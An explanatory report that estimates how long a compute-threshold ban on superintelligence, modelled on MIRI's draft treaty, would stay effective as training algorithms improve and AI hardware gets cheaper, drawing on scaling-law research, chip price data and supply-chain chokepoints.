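# How long a compute-based ban on superintelligence could hold as hardware and algorithms improve

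## What a compute-based ban limits and why the limits weaken

A compute-based ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use to train AI, in order to prevent AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban uses computing power as a proxy for capability because no inspector can measure in advance how capable a model will be. An inspector can count chips and work out how many calculations they could have done. The ban therefore caps calculations, on the assumption that a small enough number of them can't produce a superintelligence. How long that assumption stays safe depends on how quickly AI developers learn to train more capable models with fewer calculations.

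A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computers set these numbers through training, in which they run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Many developers also do post-training, which is further training of an existing model, often on narrower material or by rewarding good answers. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. All of these processes rely on multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation). The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

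AI chips do very large numbers of these operations at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Any collection of hardware with that much capacity counts as one H100-equivalent.

### Why regulators count chips

Developers need data and algorithms as well as computing power, so a regulator could in principle restrict any of the three. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, gives the case for restricting compute. Large-scale AI development takes a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to detect than a dataset or an idea. Governments can deny people access to chips, and inspectors can measure the chips' operations per second, memory and connections to other devices. A regulator can't control an algorithm this way, because people on other continents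 can start using it the same day a researcher publishes it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) had already examined at length how governments might use compute to steer AI.

AI chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty explains that the treaty relies on this bottleneck. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Most of the chips end up in giant data centers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares these to small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, which makes them hard to hide.

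### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, with commentary and precedents from arms control. Its two main limits apply to training and cluster size. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must move it into a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university lab has. MIRI chose the cluster limit to leave most households unaffected, since a single H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

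The treaty allows training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the limit of 10^24 FLOP only under supervision. The developer must first give the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list. Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. Without that rule, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to the computation already spent on an existing model.

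The draft also stops developers from using low-precision arithmetic to understate their compute. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to lower the official count by converting low-precision operations into a smaller number of 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with what existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would let people keep using those models but forbid anyone from training similar ones from scratch. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the limit there. First, nobody knows what scale of training produces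 dangerous capability, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Second, they expected algorithms to improve before any treaty took effect, so that a model trained at the limit on the treaty's first day would already outperform a 2025 model trained with the same amount of compute.

The cluster limit is there to make the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Real training runs lose much of that to delays in moving data around. At half speed, a group of chips just small enough to escape registration would need the following times:

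| Total training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100-equivalents at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, training needs approval and monitoring | About 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Above this, post-training is illegal | About 5 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Above this, all training is illegal | About 4 years |

Illegal training on half a million dollars' worth of unmonitored chips would take four years, which Scher and colleagues call infeasibly slow. The other two rows are less reassuring. Someone with a legal cluster could pass the post-training limit in five months without inspectors present. The cluster limit alone leaves enough time for this, so the draft has to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

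The technical body can propose changes to these numbers, and its director can impose an urgent change for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep it. This procedure is important because the same numbers give less protection every year.

### Plan A and Plan S

The main rival to a long halt is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended in July 2026 in a story called *AI 2040*. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A opens all AI research to public view, puts nearly all chips into data centers that both countries can audit, and lets AI advance under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Under the alternative, Plan S, the world shuts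 down frontier development for years or decades and resumes once it has worked out how to do so safely. The AI Futures Project thinks the best versions of Plan S admit from the start that the shutdown will end. It thinks even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, as quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*.

MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades if necessary, so the disagreement is partly about how long such an arrangement can survive. Part of the difficulty is political. The START nuclear treaties lasted about thirty years, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two. Alexander also gives a technical reason for hurrying, which is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, two governments that don't trust each other can no longer verify a deal, because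 either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Astral Codex Ten expects this to happen within a few decades. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter favoured heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Neither estimate has a published calculation behind it, and they differ by enough to matter.

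### Three ways a fixed limit weakens

If governments adopted MIRI's compute limits and never updated them, better algorithms, cheaper hardware and decentralized training would each weaken the ban in a different way.

As researchers improve model designs, training procedures and the choice of training data, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of 3× a year for this improvement; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5×. The best model that can be trained within a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore improves every year. The cluster limit weakens in the same way. To restrict capability equally tightly, inspectors would have to lower the size at which they start monitoring clusters to a third of the previous year's level. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year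 and less than one after three, which approaches the power of home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of progress at the ordinary rate of 3× a year. A treaty body would have time to anticipate problems caused by steady progress, but it might have almost no warning of an invention like the transformer.

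Cheaper hardware doesn't change the FLOP a training run requires, but it lets more people pay for one. If the price of computing fell tenfold, the $500,000 cluster at the edge of the MIRI limit would cost $50,000, which a small business or a prosperous hobbyist could afford. Owning more chips than the limit allows would still be illegal, since the limit is based on capacity rather than price, but enforcement would become harder. Intelligence agencies have few suspects while only states and large companies can afford a forbidden training run, and each fall in price adds more. A group that could already afford one can also hide a larger project within the same budget.

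Decentralized training removes the need for one large site. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. That is a large part of why a big training run is easy to find. If the chips can do more work between exchanges, they can be spread across many sites and communicate over ordinary network connections. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s, about $31 million of hardware at 2025 prices, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks at half their peak speed, if communication between the groups added no time.

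Such a network would be illegal under the MIRI draft, which treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same task. Scher and colleagues picked 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But an inspector who visits any one of the sixty-three rooms sees a cluster of permitted size. To find the violation, someone has to discover that chips in different rooms are working together on the same task.

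Gains in algorithms and hardware multiply. If a capability needs a third of the computation it used to, and each operation costs half as much, the capability costs a sixth as much. How well decentralized training works then determines whether the remaining hardware has to be somewhere easy to notice. To address these causes, MIRI's draft also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and decentralized methods.

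All of this assumes that danger comes from new, large training runs. Inference takes far less computing power than training, so if a treaty arrives after someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on stopping early, but there may be little time to do so. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff. That is two years before the deal in Plan A, a scenario that several of them also wrote. A new approach to AI that needed little computation would also get past a FLOP limit, however early the treaty began.

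Whoever enforces such a ban must first measure how fast algorithms and hardware are improving and how well training works when it is spread across many sites. They can then calculate how many years a given limit will hold, and how quickly governments must lower it to make it hold longer. Lowering the limit works only until it reaches machines that ordinary people own. Governments need other tools in place before then, such as control of existing chips, restrictions on research, and ways to find a dangerous project that uses no more computing power than a harmless one.

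## Measuring how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

To measure how fast algorithms are improving, researchers fix a level of performance and work out how much compute each year's methods need to reach it. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10^23 FLOP and this year's need 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Large training runs are so expensive that hardly anyone trains the same model with both old and new methods, so researchers have to estimate the improvement from models that differ in size, data and date. Their estimates range from about 1.2× to 60× a year, largely because they measure different things.

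### Loss and scaling laws

Most estimates concern pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. The usual metric is the loss (also called log-perplexity), which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

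Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The relationship is a power law, which, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The version that most later work uses comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to the losses of real models. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the formula also gives the lowest loss that a set of methods can reach with a given amount of compute.

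A company with a curve like that can calculate its efficiency gain directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. By following the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model's performance. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.3×. Davidson guesses that rumours of gains of "10x/year" come from calculations of this kind. Outsiders don't have the companies' scaling curves, so they have had to estimate the gains another way.

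### The historical estimate

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected test results for more than 400 language models on one of three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. They found all the data the formula requires for about 231 of these models, which date from 2012 to 2023.

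Ho and colleagues then added time to the scaling law. They assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging both the model and its dataset by constant factors. In the formula, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, and let the data determine the growth rates. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add up:

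1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times of effective parameters, effective data and effective compute, respectively. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3× a year down to 1.8×. They also tried around 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten best gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would cut the compute needed 256-fold each year, so the statistics alone hardly limit how fast progress could be.

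The estimated gains from 2014 to 2023 compound to about 22,000×, or 3× a year. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. They also warn that their results aren't compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern innovation. This warning matters because a ban would confine developers to small models.

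Another weakness of the fit is that compute and methods improved together over those years, so a statistical model can easily attribute gains from one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. That would still leave a gain of about 2,200× over nine years, or about 2.4× a year.

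Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution separately. They used their formula to predict the loss of a transformer and of other designs with the same size and data, then calculated how much more compute the other designs would need to match the transformer. Their estimate was 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. MIRI bases its warning that a single invention can equal two years of ordinary progress on this estimate.

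### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× gain by experiment. They trained small models, changing one innovation at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the changes gained less than 2×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that five popular refinements together gained less than 1.5×. All the tested changes combined, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9× more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after Gundlach and colleagues allowed for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 stayed below 100×, or at most about 1.5× a year.

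They propose that model size explains the missing gains. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and the gap between the designs widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29× as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77×, and extending them to 2023 levels gives several hundred.

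Another improvement also saved more compute at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, and correcting this reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360× reduction that Gundlach and colleagues can account for by 2023. The other improvements they counted together contribute only about 2.6×. However, the large figures are extrapolations from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones of 2023. The total also excludes gains from better data, because Gundlach and colleagues found the existing estimates too uncertain.

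If they are right, some of the historical 3× a year came from growth in compute. Training budgets for notable models rose by about 4.1× a year, and each increase made the transformer's advantage over the LSTM larger. In a fit like Ho's, this appears as new algorithmic progress every year, even in years when nobody invented anything. A training limit would stop that part of the gain. The measured rate also depends on the starting point, since progress that looks exponential against an LSTM can be close to zero against a transformer. An enforcer should therefore measure from the best methods known when the ban begins.

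In Davidson's example, a company corrects for growing compute by running its 2026 methods with only its 2025 budget, 10^25 FLOP, and asking how much compute its 2025 methods would need to match the result. In his invented figures, they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5× rather than 3.3×. He expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably compare methods every few months and compute grows little in between. This is compatible with the view of Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at more than a decade, in which compute grew enormously.

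The slow rate from these experiments does not apply directly to MIRI's training limit, though. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves from 10^16 FLOP upward. A developer working just under 10^24 FLOP has a hundred million times that much compute and already gets most of the transformer's advantage. New methods that need scale may well work there too. The slow rate would be a better guide only if governments lowered the limit a lot.

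### The acceleration of 2026

None of this work measures the strongest recent models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that do, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose only from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for deciding when to slow down. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

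METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed losses that OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

These figures don't give a rate of algorithmic efficiency, because the chart's horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka writes that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. A company can lower its loss by running old methods on ten times the compute or much better methods on the same compute, and either could produce the same point on OpenAI's chart. Only the better methods would help someone who had to stay under a training limit. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should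 bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss, so something must have changed. Compute may have grown faster, methods and data may have improved faster, or both, so it would be wrong to multiply Ho's 3× by seven.

The break may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then also use computing capacity that had built up. On this account, the steep line reflects accumulated research and computing capacity being put to use at once, and the underlying research progressed at an ordinary speed. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

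There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. He doubts that the shape of the graph is an artifact but allows that it could be. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of next-token prediction doesn't measure.

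### What pretraining loss leaves out

Loss on a fixed text is a poor measure of improvements in training data. If two models are trained on different datasets, one may score better just because its dataset resembles the test text. Ho's estimate includes some gains from better data, but can't separate them from gains from better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got around this by testing models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They trained the models using different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements made training 12.0× more efficient through better data and 3.7× through better recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, and together they come to about 1.9× a year. Recipes alone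 would give only 1.2× a year.

Patel and Han think better data may matter less for larger models, which have enough spare capacity to absorb a lot of low-quality text. If so, careful data selection helps most at the small scales where a ban would force people to work, which is a problem for the ban. They also think the main value of work on model design was to make larger training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A training limit would remove much of that value.

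Post-training is a bigger omission. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Similarly, Mowshowitz says that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, while the models became far more capable.

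Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. It finds that their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds elsewhere, freezing pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, or that the improvement would continue if developers could work only on post-training and inference.

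Inference also adds capability. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so letting it run for longer can often improve its answers. Those extra steps don't reduce the base model's loss, and a training limit doesn't count the compute they use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes other inventions that let models handle much longer documents. Beyond a certain length, the original transformer needed so much memory that its chips would have sat almost idle. A test on short passages would largely miss the benefit of solving that problem.

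One way to include everything is to measure how much training compute a newcomer needs to match an earlier leading model's capability, rather than its loss. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had used the least training compute yet to reach some level of capability. The compute needed fell by roughly 16× to 60× a year. Post-training accounts for part of the difference from Ho's figure.

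Followers also have advantages that a leader lacks. They know the capability is possible, they can copy published techniques, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. The follower rates are therefore a fair guide to how soon people could reproduce existing models with little compute. They are less informative about the first superintelligence, because its developers would have no earlier one to copy.

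### Steady and sudden progress

A ban can adapt to steady algorithmic gains, because an enforcer can measure the factor by which the compute needed falls each year and lower the limits to match. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up between 2012 and 2023, although their method is too coarse to detect short bursts. But progress that looks smooth when averaged over a decade can come from a few large jumps with little change between them, and the results from Gundlach and colleagues appear to fit this pattern.

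If the transformer reduced the compute needed by 77× by the standards of 2017, it equalled about four years of progress at 3× a year, not two. Jumps can also happen outside pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its capability index sped up by 90%, around the time reasoning models appeared.

An enforcer would get little warning of the next jump in algorithmic efficiency, because past trends don't predict it and early tests may understate it. Comparing an LSTM with a transformer on small models would have shown a gain of 7.9×, a tenth of the transformer's gain at the scale developers were already using. Under a ban, most researchers might only be able to train small models legally. A design could look unremarkable in every permitted experiment and then do much better in a secret, larger run.

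Discoveries can also accumulate unnoticed. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company accumulated two years of research while its loss barely moved, and the results then arrived within months. MIRI's draft allows emergency changes, but these help only once somebody has told the treaty body about the discovery. To hold through one surprise the size of the transformer, a limit would have to start at least seven times lower than steady progress alone would require, or 46 times lower at the top of Ho's interval.

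### Low, middle and high rates

The evidence is too mixed to support a single forecast, so planners should test any compute limit against several rates of algorithmic progress. The rates below assume that research continues freely, which a ban would be meant to prevent, and do not account for any physical limit on efficiency.

| Rate | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^24 FLOP now |
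|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | 20 months | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Middle | 3× | 8 months | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| High | 10× | 4 months | 10^21 FLOP |

The low rate is the highest consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results. It fits if most future inventions need more compute than the ban permits. Even then, it is slightly optimistic about how long the ban would hold, because Patel and Han found 1.9× a year at small scale once they included better data, and the lower end of Ho's interval is 1.8×.

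The middle rate, 3×, comes from Ho's historical estimate. That estimate is probably too high for pretraining at fixed compute, because some of the past gain came from growing training runs. But it also leaves out post-training, which has contributed a great deal since 2023, and this omission biases it downward. Nobody has measured which error is larger, so 3× remains a reasonable central assumption.

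No published measurement gives exactly 10× a year, but that figure matches the rumours Davidson mentions. It falls between 6.3×, the top of Ho's interval for pretraining alone, and 16×, the bottom of MIRI's range for followers. OpenAI's recent losses make it harder to dismiss but don't confirm it. Followers may exceed 10× for a year or two while reproducing an existing model. Sustaining 60× a year for a decade would mean a total gain of about 6 × 10^17, and two years of data on followers don't justify assuming that.

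## Measuring how fast hardware gets cheaper and whether that could be stopped

Computing gets cheaper more slowly than algorithms improve, but the fall in its price is easier to measure and perhaps easier to stop. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, while algorithmic efficiency, growing 3× a year, doubles about every eight months.

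If prices keep falling at Epoch's rate, the $500,000 cluster at the edge of the MIRI limit will cost $50,000 after about six years and $5,000 after less than twelve.

### AI chips in data centers

Epoch measures performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It defines performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as higher performance. The 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year.

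The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and progress over that period was very uneven. Price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An enforcer measuring it in mid-2024 would have thought hardware progress had nearly stopped.

Longer records give a somewhat lower rate. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 1.32× a year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while their release prices doubled about every five. Together these imply that performance per dollar doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4× a year.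 A planner could reasonably use 1.5× as the central rate and 1.3× as a slow one.

Prices can also fall without any improvement in technology. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip gave 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB200 gave 1.8 times. Epoch prices Google's chip at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at what customers pay, so some of this gap is Nvidia's profit. A government that made its own chips wouldn't pay that profit. A ban might also reduce demand so much that sellers had to give up their profit margins. Either could suddenly cut prices by as much as two or three years of ordinary progress would.

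Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory on Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units, and when it is too low, the units sit idle. A chip's rated FLOP per second can therefore overstate how much useful training it can do.

For inference, though, a FLOP count can understate progress. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, according to an index in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×, so a regulator who counted only FLOP per second would have missed the rest of the growth.

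Chips also need less electricity for the same work. Epoch puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies nearer 30%. In its example, Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which also works out to about 30% a year. At either rate, a hidden cluster built two or three years later would need half as much power for the same capacity, making it harder for inspectors to find by looking for unusual electricity use.

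### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Home hardware has improved much less. TechSpot, a website that tests graphics cards, compared the gaming performance that about $500 bought in different years. Performance rose by 140% between 2010 and 2015 and more than doubled again by 2020, but grew only 50% from 2020 to 2025, or about 8% a year. Frame rates in games are only a rough guide to how well a card would train an AI model, but memory growth has also slowed. Nvidia's GTX 1070 had 8 gigabytes in 2016, and the RTX 5070 has 12 nearly ten years later.

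Home computing got more expensive in 2026. In July, TechSpot (2026) found graphics cards selling for an average of 16% above their launch prices across ten countries, and the RTX 5090, which buyers increasingly use for AI, selling for 94% above. TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'* reports that laptop memory cost nearly six times what it had before the shortage. Phone prices are rising too, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) quotes Samsung's finance chief as expecting memory to stay scarce through 2028.

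AI is a large part of the reason. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory. It expected AI to use the equivalent of nearly 20% of the world's memory output in 2026, while total capacity grew by only 10 to 15% a year.

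A ban that ended AI chip production would free much of this capacity for ordinary devices. One of its first effects could therefore be cheaper and better home computers, which are the machines governments would find hardest to monitor.

If both trends continued for ten years, $500 would buy a little over twice the gaming performance, while a dollar spent on data-center chips would buy 54 times as much computing. But individuals could also buy data-center chips once they became cheap enough, unless the law prevented it.

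### Total capacity grows faster than price-performance

The world's AI computing capacity has grown much faster than 49% a year because companies have also been spending more. According to Epoch's sales data, quarterly spending on the AI chips it tracks rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase in 2025 dollars. Each dollar also bought 2.5 times as much performance, so the new capacity sold per quarter rose about fortyfold.

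Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in capacity per dollar, suggests that spending accounts for about 1.7× a year. Higher spending also explains much of the growth in the compute used for individual training runs. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models grows 5× a year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5×.

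A ban would remove most of the growth that comes from spending. Companies wouldn't pay billions for chips they couldn't legally use, and a secret project would have to keep its budget small enough to hide. The project's capacity would then grow only as fast as price-performance improved, so planners who used the 2.5× figure would greatly overestimate how fast it could expand.

### Physical and economic limits

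Chipmakers are running out of some ways to make computing cheaper. They have fitted more transistors (tiny switches) onto each chip by shrinking them, but chipmakers now work at scales approaching individual atoms. Chips are also close to the largest area that a lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, can expose at once. Nvidia responded in 2024 by joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor. This makes the processor faster, but mainly by using more silicon, so it does less to lower the cost of each operation.

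Smaller number formats were another source of progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers on dedicated matrix units made chips about ten times faster. Developers now commonly use 8 or 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips only about four times faster, if models could still learn with such imprecise numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that these gains will continue. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, for mixing formats, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found.

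The economic limit is the price of manufacturing. TechSpot's figures show the price of TSMC's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, rising from about $6,000 in 2016 to about $29,000 in 2026, or about 17% a year. New processes must therefore get at least 17% more computing out of each wafer every year to keep the cost per unit of computing from rising.

This limit already seems to constrain gaming cards. It constrains data-center chips less, because their buyers will pay for expensive wafers and some of the price is profit that competition could reduce. Epoch expects the current growth in training compute, cost and power to continue through 2030, so enforcers of a ban that began now couldn't count on physical or economic limits to slow progress in its first few years. A slowdown is likely after that because wafers are expensive, but enforcers can't tell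 from wafer prices when it will start.

### Where production could be stopped

Governments could also slow hardware progress deliberately, because AI chip production depends on so few companies. TSMC relies on ASML's machines to print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the memory and the processor together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

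Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component goes to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four leading American designers of AI chips:

| Step | Companies | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Not estimated; the machines serve all advanced chips |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, for nearly all AI chips | About 11% of wafers in 2024 and 2025 |
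| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded in 2025 |

Judging by the table, a ban should restrict memory and packaging before it restricts the fabs. Halting HBM production would hurt AI but have little effect on phones and PCs. It might even help them, since the memory companies could make standard memory instead. Closing the most advanced fabs would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, although Epoch expects AI's share of those fabs' output to rise.

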